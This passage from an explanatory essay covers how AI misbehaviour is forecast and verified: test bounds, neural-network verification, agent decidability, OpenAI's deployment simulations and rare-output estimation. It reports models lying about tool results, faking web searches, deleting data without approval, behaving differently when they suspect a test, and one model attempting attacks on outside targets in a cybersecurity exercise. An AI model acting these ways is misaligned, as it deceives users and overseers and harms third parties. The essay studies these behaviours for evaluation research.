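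Farzaneh and colleagues also tested four versions of the simulator, each more realistic than the last. The first calculated signal strength from distance alone, the second added obstructions, the third added rapid fluctuations, and the fourth had the same dynamics as the real environment. The errors fell at each step, most of all between the first version and the middle ones. They didn't reach zero even in the fourth, because the system still had to infer the noise, and different noise values can fit the same measurements.

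### A guarantee and what it requires

Because the inferred noise is uncertain, the system can also draw several noise values and produce a set of possible reports. Farzaneh and colleagues decide which reports to keep and when to stop using *conformal calibration*, which sets thresholds based on past cases with known answers. The user chooses an error rate *e* and a risk *d*. With probability at least 1 − *d*, the calibrated thresholds produce sets that lack an acceptable report in at most a fraction *e* of cases. If no thresholds pass, the system gives no answer.

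Suppose *e* is 10% and there are 150 calibration cases, as in the experiment. A threshold with a true failure rate of 10% would fail about 15 times, and would fail 7 times or fewer only about 1.4% of the time, so 7 failures are good evidence that the true rate is lower. The system also corrects for trying many thresholds, since one of them might do well by luck.

The guarantee is an average over cases like those used for calibration, and doesn't give the probability that the answer is right in a given case. In the experiment, another language model decided which reports were acceptable, so the guarantee is also only as reliable as that model's judgement.

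The largest limitation is that calibration needs the true counterfactual for every past case. Farzaneh and colleagues could get these counterfactuals only because their "real" network was a computer program, the ns-3 network emulator, which they reran with the new request and the same random seed. An operator with physical masts can't recreate the same radio conditions to try other settings, so it would have no true counterfactuals with which to calibrate or score the method.

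Even the emulator's answer depends on a design choice. If a request adds three users, reusing the seed doesn't settle which random numbers the new users should get, or whether the original users should keep theirs. Two emulators with the same probabilities could handle this differently and so produce different "true" counterfactuals. The experiment therefore shows that replaying inferred noise can work when the simulator and the environment are built alike, but not which causal model is right for a physical network.

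### Average effects need much less

Many decisions about AI systems don't need individual counterfactuals. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) separates what would happen under a different policy from what would have happened in one recorded case. The user who lost the file is asking the second question, but a developer deciding whether the assistant should always make backups only needs to answer the first.

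In the driving example, a manufacturer that makes its cars brake instead of swerve can expect crashes to fall from 200 to 100 per 1,000 encounters. This is true in all three rows of the table, although the rows differ in who would have been spared. In the first row, braking would have prevented half of the 200 crashes and caused no new ones, while in the last it would have prevented all 200 and caused 100 others.

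Buesing and colleagues proved that if the causal model is correct, the average of the counterfactuals computed for every recorded run equals the effect of the intervention. Oberst and Sontag apply this result to each patient's record. They point out that causal models that fit the same probabilities agree on the total improvement from a new policy, but can divide it among the patients differently.

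Kim and colleagues showed in November 2026 that the same freedom extends to training. Policy-gradient methods adjust an agent's weights in the direction that raises its average reward. They estimate that direction from sample runs, so luck makes the estimate noisy. Kim and colleagues compare each run with counterfactual runs that share its environmental noise, which cancels out much of the luck. They proved that the estimate is correct on average for any causal model that matches the environment's transition probabilities, as long as the counterfactuals are exact for that model. The choice of model affects only how noisy the estimate is. In the driving example, a developer could assume any of the three rows, and training would on average push the car equally strongly towards braking.

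Questions about averages still depend on the environment, because answering them requires measuring how often braking leads to a crash. Trials can measure this, but ordinary records can mislead. In Rawat's example, engines have one of two hidden grades, which are equally common. An engine left in service deteriorates with probability 0.3 if it has the first grade and 0.7 if it has the second. Past managers kept 25% of the first grade in service and 75% of the second. Of the engines they kept, 60% deteriorated, but 50% would have deteriorated if they had kept every engine.

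Knowing the agent helps the analyst avoid this bias. The managers could see something that the analyst couldn't, but an AI agent acts only on what it has read and its own random draws. A complete log therefore contains everything about the environment that could have influenced its choice. The analyst can measure the average effect of an action without the bias by comparing cases where the agent had read the same things but acted differently because of its random draws. Long sessions rarely repeat word for word, so the analyst has to group similar ones or run new trials.

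## The view that the uncertainty lies in inputs no one has run

New trials, like old logs, cover only the inputs that appear in them. Apart from the randomness of sampling, a single run shows how an assistant responds to a particular prompt. It is much harder to find out whether *any* prompt would make the assistant delete files without permission. Finding one such prompt would settle the question, but ruling them all out requires knowing how the assistant responds to every prompt it could receive.

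Testing the XOR network on every possible input takes four runs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A billion computers that each ran a billion prompts a second for a billion years would run about 3 × 10^34 of them. Most of the prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^1,000 prompts to run.

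The environment still matters on this view, because it determines which inputs the system receives. If a developer knew that an assistant would receive only the same 1,000 prompts, they could run them all.

### What a million clean tests support

Developers usually test a sample of prompts. If each use fails with probability *p*, then *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. When every test passes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%.

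| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in a thousand | 3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 in a billion | 3 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but only testing every prompt could show that it is zero. A network that misbehaves on only one prompt in 10^5,000 would pass almost any test that samples prompts.

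The bound also depends on how the developer chose the tests, because a million rewordings of the same few requests are not a million independent samples. Like any rate estimated from samples, the bound no longer applies if users start sending a different mix of prompts. An attacker can cause this deliberately, and a prompt that ordinary users would send once in a trillion uses can become common once someone posts it online. People who have the weights can also try to estimate rarer failures or look for their triggers directly, instead of waiting for one to appear in a sample.

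### Proving something about every input at once

*Formal verification* means proving that a network has some property for every input in a stated region, without running the inputs one at a time. For example, the XOR network has infinitely many possible inputs if x1 and x2 can be any numbers between 0 and 1. As before, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2. We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.

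The quickest method is to work out a range for each unit in turn. Here h1 lies between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, so y lies between −2 and 2. That range for y is correct but too loose to be useful, because it allows h1 to be 2 while h2 is 0, which never happens.

Splitting the problem into two cases solves it:

- If x1 + x2 is at most 1, then h2 is 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is at most 1.
- If x1 + x2 is more than 1, then y = (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1) = 2 − (x1 + x2), which is less than 1.

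The strongest verifiers combine these two methods. They calculate ranges, and where a range is too loose, they split a ReLU into its "off" and "on" cases and recalculate. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could need 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Tight ranges usually eliminate most of them early.

### Why the worst case is hard

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that this difficulty is general. For ReLU networks, deciding whether any input in a given region leads to an output in a given range is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The known methods take exponential time on some cases.

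The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each with three parts. For example:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

1. The network has one input for each letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. It computes "not A" as 1 − A.
3. It computes each clause as 1 − ReLU(1 − the sum of its three parts). This is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is.
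4. It adds up the clauses. The total is 3 only if all three are true.

If only B is true, the third clause fails and the total is 2. If B and C are both true, the total is 3, so the puzzle has a solution. Because a network also accepts inputs such as 0.4, it needs one more output per letter. For A, this output is ReLU(½ − A) + ReLU(A − ½) − ½, which is 0 only when A is 0 or 1. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether such a network can reach its maximum total while these extra outputs are 0 could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

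An earlier proof from 2017 had a flaw at this last step, since its version of the extra output allowed every number between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange repaired it and showed that the problem stays NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer, so simplifying the architecture doesn't remove the difficulty. Limiting the number of ReLUs does remove it, because once we know which ReLUs are on, the rest of the problem is linear and computers can solve it quickly.

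The theorem describes how the computation needed to verify a network grows across all possible networks, including ones built to encode puzzles. It doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Trained networks are often easier to verify than the worst case, though still hard. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. For each of 10,000 images per classifier, a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds to determine whether a small change to the image could change the label. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, or 5%. The share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the classifiers.

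On one of these classifiers, the verifier proved for 66% of the images that the label would stay correct even if every colour value changed by up to 2/255. An image has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to five settings within that range, so each proof covers up to 10^2,147 images. A large number of inputs therefore doesn't by itself make verification fail. It works here because the images covered by each proof are close together and the network processes most of them in a similar way.

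The competition's benchmarks show the scale at which researchers currently work. They are the questions the organisers set, and the tools did not necessarily solve them all.

| Network | Parameters | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Does its advice obey a rule across a range of flight situations? |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Can changing colour values by up to 1/255 change the label? |
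| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Can a small change to the image change the label? |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Can changing selected pixels, from one to all of them, change the label? |

In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) report a complete proof of one such property for the larger CIFAR-100 network. They identify GPU memory as the practical limit. The weights of a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes, and the verifier needs more memory for its own calculations. By splitting the weights between two GPUs, they reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the results.

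The vision transformers are the closest of these to a language model because they share its basic architecture, but they have only two or three layers and label about 60% of images correctly. The seven-billion-parameter language model that McGrath and colleagues studied is about 90,000 times larger. The question about them is also much narrower than a safety question about a language model, because it covers tiny changes to one image rather than every possible prompt.

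One language benchmark tests whether a classifier recognises, for example, that a user is asking a chatbot if it is a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the classifier, which takes those numbers as input and has about 4,000 parameters. The proof covers every point in a box drawn around known rewordings of a sentence, so it doesn't apply if a user finds a rewording that falls outside the box.

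Proofs also have weaknesses. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the real network rounds its numbers, so results very close to a boundary can change. Verifiers can also have bugs, so the competition tests for them with 100 networks made from 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, similar to the networks in Sälzer and Lange's proof.

Verification tools may improve quickly. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write a new verifier over two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition, behind α,β-CROWN.

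### Transformers with and without a length limit

A question is *decidable* if some program is guaranteed to eventually give the right answer in every case. A network with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts, so a program can run them all. It is therefore decidable whether any of them makes the network misbehave, even if there are 10^5,000 prompts.

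Without a length limit, the answer depends on the details of the model. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether a given transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) asked the same about transformers in which a position can be restricted to using information only from earlier positions, as in language models.

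| Texts and arithmetic | Decidable? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, with precision that is unlimited or grows with the text | No | No general method exists |
| Up to a stated length | Yes | NP-complete, relative to that length |
| Any length, with fixed precision | Yes | NEXPTIME-hard: provably more than polynomial time |
| Any length, fixed precision, Bergsträßer and colleagues' version | Yes | EXPSPACE-complete: provably exponential memory |

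Fixed precision helps because a transformer that rounds its numbers can't distinguish all long texts from one another. In the models that Sälzer and colleagues studied, any long enough accepted text contains a stretch that can be removed, leaving a shorter text that is also accepted, so the program only has to check texts up to a certain length. That length can still be enormous. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that fairly small transformers can count up to 2^(2^*N*), which is about 18 billion billion when *N* is 6, and that the length of the shortest accepted text can grow at a similar rate.

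No real model could process a text that long, so these results have little bearing on models with an ordinary length limit. The proofs also use simplified attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. Sälzer and colleagues say it is unclear whether their hardness results hold for the smoother attention that language models use.

### Models that can keep writing, and agents with tools

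A transformer's output can be unlimited, as well as its input. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its intermediate text can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. No program can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever finish, so no program can determine for every such transformer whether it will ever write a particular word.

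Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most proofs of this kind let the model's context window or precision grow with the text, but both are fixed in a deployed model. What a real system can compute depends on how its software handles text that no longer fits. If the software replaces old text with a summary, the system behaves like a machine with a fixed amount of memory, which must eventually stop or repeat itself. If the model can read and write an external memory without limit, the system can compute anything a Turing machine can. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, similarly distinguish a single fixed transformer from an agent with memory.

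Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply the same reasoning to agents that run programs. In their example, an agent starts program P, waits for it to finish, and then runs a program that wipes the disk. To predict whether the disk survives, we have to predict whether P finishes, and no method can do that for every P. The difficulty comes from P, a tool in the agent's environment, even though the agent's own rule is transparent.

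The problem becomes decidable if the tools have a time limit, the context has a maximum length and the stored values have a maximum size. Removing any one of these limits makes it undecidable again. Even with all three, an inspector who can only watch what the agent does in chosen contexts may need *V*^*L* + *L* − 1 observations, where *L* is the number of entries in the context and *V* is the number of values each entry can take. With ten entries of 100 values each, that is about 10^20 observations.

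Franco and Gershenson prove this with an agent that passes through every possible context before repeating one. If the inspector leaves out a single context, a harmless agent looks exactly the same as one that runs the dangerous program only in that context. Reading the agent's full description avoids this limitation, but the problem is still PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

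The paper's title overstates these results. They rule out a verification method that works for every agent, but a developer only has to verify one agent and can design it to be easy to verify. For example, if the operating system gives an agent no permission to delete files, nobody has to search its possible contexts to know that it can't delete them directly.

### An argument from Kolmogorov complexity

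Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power could remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity.

Hasan considers single cases, each with an input, the system's output and a policy that the output should follow. Hasan claims that once cases are complex enough, any fixed, sound verifier will fail to certify some whose output does follow the policy.

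1. Suppose the verifier can prove, for some very large *n*, a statement of the form "this case follows the policy and its complexity is more than *n*".
2. A program can then go through all possible proofs until it finds one like this, and print the case. The program is short, because it only needs the verifier's rules and the number *n*.
3. A short program has now printed the case, so the case's complexity is low after all, which contradicts the statement.

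The proof works, but it doesn't show that some compliant cases can't be certified. It only rules out proving both halves of the statement together, and the contradiction comes entirely from the half about complexity, which a safety verifier doesn't need to prove. For example, if the policy forbids delete commands, a verifier can read a log of a million random characters and confirm that it contains none, without determining how complex the log is. The same applies to any policy that a program can check for a given case, including Hasan's own example of a minimum stopping distance.

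For some policies the conclusion is true for a different reason. If a policy concerns whether a program will ever finish, no verifier can certify every compliant case, because of the same result that limits predictions about agents. This holds only if there is no limit on the length of the cases. With a limit, there would be finitely many cases, and a verifier could in principle store all the answers in a table.

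The argument therefore doesn't apply to a fixed network with a limited context. It also doesn't concern the search through unseen inputs, since each case already includes the output. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output instead of relying on a general verifier. But Hasan's definition counts a case as certified if any valid proof exists, so the limit, if real, would also rule out some of those attached proofs.

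### Whether to call this uncertainty

For a fixed network with a finite set of inputs, the weights determine whether any prompt triggers bad behaviour. One side of the dispute concludes that nothing about the network is uncertain and that finding out whether such a prompt exists is only intractable. Franco and Gershenson use "intractable" for agents with limits on time, context and stored values.

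This view starts from the evaluator, who has to decide whether to release a model and can't run 10^5,000 prompts. Like the model's response to an untried prompt, the googolth digit of π is fixed, but someone who has to bet on it without computing it should treat all ten digits as equally likely. An evaluator with limited computing power likewise has to assign a probability to whether some prompt triggers bad behaviour, as they would for a coin they can't see. Under cryptographic assumptions, some networks can contain behaviour that no efficient inspector can detect, even with the weights.

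The two sides agree on the facts and differ over what to call the uncertainty. The name doesn't affect the release decision, because either way the evaluator has an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate after a million clean tests and must judge whether that is low enough. It does affect what to try next. A faster verifier, a shorter maximum prompt or a network designed for easier verification could settle an intractable question. So could finding one bad prompt by luck, since anyone can confirm it by running it. None of these would settle a non-identifiable question like the one about models A and B.

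## How much forecast error comes from the environment in practice

A developer who has a model's weights can still wrongly forecast how often it will misbehave after release, because people send different messages than expected or because the test conditions differ from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for OpenAI's models. The largest errors came from the test conditions, though part of the cause was probably a fault that OpenAI could fix.

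### Forecasting a release from old conversations

Their method, deployment simulation, reuses conversations that people had with the previous model. To forecast GPT-5.4, for example, they used conversations with GPT-5.2.

1. Take a random sample of conversations and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and keep everything up to that point.
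3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have a grader, which is another language model, check the reply for each known type of misbehaviour. An automated audit also looks for new types.
5. Use the share of replies that misbehave as the forecast. After the release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

The forecast is an average over many conversations, so it doesn't need the untestable assumptions about noise that individual counterfactuals require.

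The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). For GPT-5.4, it tracked 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and nine kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. The researchers fixed their final GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the outcomes but after the release, because they had improved the simulation in the meantime. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

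### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave, was correct in 7 of 13 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

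OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares 60 forecasts of misbehaviour rates with the observed rates and reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because some types of misbehaviour are about a hundred times more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

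Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat this simple guess, but the data did not support it. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of cases. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table gives some of their rates, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Type of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
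|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A few categories dominate the average. Excluding the fabricated facts category would make the average favour the simulation, while excluding lying about tools would make the simulation look much worse.

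In categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of 11 cases, but in the more stable categories it was closer in only 3 of 9. Reusing the old rates works well when little changes, but developers can't use them to predict that a new model will be worse.

### Separating the environment from the inputs

When a forecast based on GPT-5.2's conversations is wrong, there are two main suspects. People may have sent GPT-5.4 different messages, or the simulation may have run GPT-5.4 under different conditions from ChatGPT. To separate the two, the researchers made one more measurement after the release. They took real conversations with GPT-5.4, removed its replies, and had GPT-5.4 write new ones in the simulation. This allows two comparisons:

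- The new replies can be compared with GPT-5.4's real ones. The weights are the same and the conversations come from the same source, so any gap beyond chance comes from the surroundings, such as the tools or the software that runs the model. This is the *environment error*.
- The new replies can also be compared with GPT-5.4's simulated replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations. The weights and the simulation are the same, so the gap comes from the change in inputs. This is the *input-shift error*.

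The two errors multiply to give the total, and they can cancel out. Here are two invented examples, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Simulated on old conversations (the forecast) | Simulated on new conversations | Observed | Input shift | Environment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 | × 2 | × 1.5 | × 3 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 1 |

The second forecast is exactly right only because two twofold errors happened to cancel. A developer who checked only the total would trust the simulation too much.

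For GPT-5.4, the largest forecast errors came mainly from the environment. Williams and colleagues calculate that the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 if the environment had been reproduced perfectly.

The worst actual forecast was for *calculator hacking*, a habit that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaves as though it had searched the web. Although OpenAI had the exact weights, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate rose. If the change in inputs explains at most a factor of 2.5, the environment must explain a factor of at least eight.

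### A fault in the simulation or an unknowable world

The result is strong evidence that a model's surroundings affect its behaviour, but much weaker evidence that those surroundings are hard to know. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error came from generating the simulated replies with a different sampling pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. OpenAI controls both pipelines and can compare them, whereas nobody can look up what a backup server would have replied to a command it never received. The numerical differences between serving systems described earlier would also count as environment error here, although they have little to do with the outside world.

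A later measurement suggests that fixing the pipeline did not eliminate environment error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) repeats the same-weights comparison with GPT-5.5 after significant changes to the simulation. The median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

Some of this error is due to chance. By the card's formula, even a perfect simulation would normally be off by a factor of up to about 2.1 if a type of misbehaviour appears about 10 times in each sample, or up to about 1.26 if it appears 100 times. Most of the errors for disallowed content were within these limits, but several for misaligned behaviour were not.

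Because of the same changes to the simulation, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened, so the GPT-5.4 study remains the fullest test of the method. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared simulations of the new and old models. Errors that affect both equally cancel out, but errors that depend on how a model uses its tools may not.

Input shift caused smaller errors at the extremes, but it is harder to eliminate because forecasters can't sample future conversations. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour varied from week to week even while the same model was in use. For the median category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation may have come from OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions during those periods. The researchers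 suggest using only the most recent conversations, which they did not do for their main forecasts.

### Forecasts from older, public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

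*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is loose, but the rates span four orders of magnitude. Old inputs can also reveal a new model's habits. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a similar rate to real use, even though the models in the original conversations never did it.

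Sheahan and Carroll report that prediction errors were about 37 times larger for types of misbehaviour linked to agents' work than for other types. Examples include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they give a model few opportunities to misbehave in these ways.

### What one reply can't show

The simulation stops after a single reply, so it doesn't predict how users react. The comparison of old and new conversations captures some of the effect of those reactions, because the GPT-5.4 conversations include people's real responses to GPT-5.4. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Their main data excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

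The method can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

The automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. The researchers knew of no other significant new type of misalignment in ChatGPT over the period. This is one success with a fairly common behaviour, and they describe it as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

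### Simulating the tools

An agent can run hundreds of commands in a single turn, and each result affects what it does next. Letting an unreleased model run those commands on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the results. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions run by OpenAI staff.

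They gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any failure that occurred at the time;
- a copy of the code as it was then, in which it could actually run commands;
- a searchable collection of commands and results from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

GPT-5.4 then judged which of two sessions, one real and one simulated, was the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time without this help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would give.

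The score is encouraging, but it measures whether the results are plausible, and plausible results are easier to produce than correct ones. An invented message reporting a successful backup may look realistic even if the real server was full. The original log, like the noise in recorded runs, becomes less useful as the new model departs from the old one's path.

A more direct check is to compare how often the model misbehaves in simulation and in real use. When GPT-5.4 replaced its own turns with simulated tools, OpenAI found that its rates of misalignment were just about within the error bars of those in real sessions. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of its real use inside OpenAI found an increase of similar size.

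Later judges identified simulated sessions more accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge, picked the simulated session as the real one 42% of the time for its own release and 42.6% for the next one. The drop from 49.5% in the original study doesn't prove that the simulation got worse, because the model under test, the judge and the sessions all differed, and a more capable judge may detect more differences.

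### An unrealistic environment is a different input

A language model receives information about a server or a disk only as text, so if a simulator returns a message that the real system would not have sent, the model gets a different prompt. Even a perfectly computed response to that prompt may be the wrong forecast of what the model would do with the real system. Environment error is therefore partly input error, but it arises during the test rather than from a change in what users send.

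Some differences matter because they show that a session is a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete sessions and classify each as real use or an evaluation. They also counted how often the tested model discussed, in its written reasoning, how it would be graded or monitored. The table gives both, in per cent.

| Source of the session | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
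|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38 | 0.12 |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 61.87 |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100 | 29.06 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 1.46 |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Simulated chats lack most of these signs because real people wrote them.

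Abdelnabi and Salem's experiment on Qwen3 showed that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test, though being able to recognise one doesn't mean that a model will.

The simulation matched real use less closely once it included tools. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Astra's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Those sessions came from several models, so the figures aren't fully comparable, and OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% more informative.

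The main result was that Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned actions and Sol received 73, but Astra might have behaved better because it suspected that someone was testing it. OpenAI therefore looked at only the tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model might suspect a test without writing that down.

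Real environments can seem like tests too. According to a reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models mention being evaluated when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and this seems to happen in both real and simulated sessions. Removing all such failures and changes from a simulation would make it less realistic.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced the reverse case of the same problem, a model that behaved badly in a simulation. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident, while another language model made up all the tool results. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to get harmful code into open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly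 excluded it.

Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence about what it would do to real targets. AISI could not tell how much these suspicions influenced Astra's actions, and was running further experiments to find out.

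## How much weights reveal beyond running the model

More experiments of this kind would show how Astra behaves in more situations, but anyone who can send it enough prompts can run them without having its weights. With no limit on the number of prompts, they could in principle learn its response to every input. The weights can therefore reduce uncertainty about untried inputs only if finding the responses from them takes less work than trying the inputs one at a time.

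People who have the weights can compute *gradients*, which measure how fast an output changes as each part of the input changes. They can also record activations during a run and analyse the weights without running the network. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly on small networks.

### Estimating the chance of a rare output

*Low-probability estimation* means estimating how often a model gives an output too rare to show up in a practical number of runs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers.

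Researchers defined eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings and English words, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. To get the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked up to 256 target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method about 65,500 runs.

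*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the change by multiplying each result by the input's original probability divided by its new one. Suppose the output appears exactly when a prompt contains a word that occurs in one prompt in a million. A developer who puts that word in half of 10,000 test prompts sees the output about 5,000 times. Each case counts as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002, so the estimate is 5,000 × 0.000002/10,000, or one in a million, which is the true rate.

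The developer has to know which inputs to favour, and Wu and Hilton used the weights to find them. One version of their method uses gradients to score every token at every position by how much it makes the target more likely, and draws high-scoring tokens more often. Another takes a random walk through possible inputs and uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. The walk can find tokens that matter only in combination.

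*Activation extrapolation* doesn't need any example of the rare output. The main version records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial cases. Suppose the output requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value occurs once in 10,000 runs. The 65,536 runs will include six or seven of each, which combine into about 43 cases in 4.3 billion, or one in a hundred million. The estimate will be wrong if the two unusual values tend to occur together. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare output's score and the highest score.

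The table gives the average loss, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. Plain sampling would almost never produce any of the targets, so the table uses the best single guess for all of them in place of a sampling result.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, two parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
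| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
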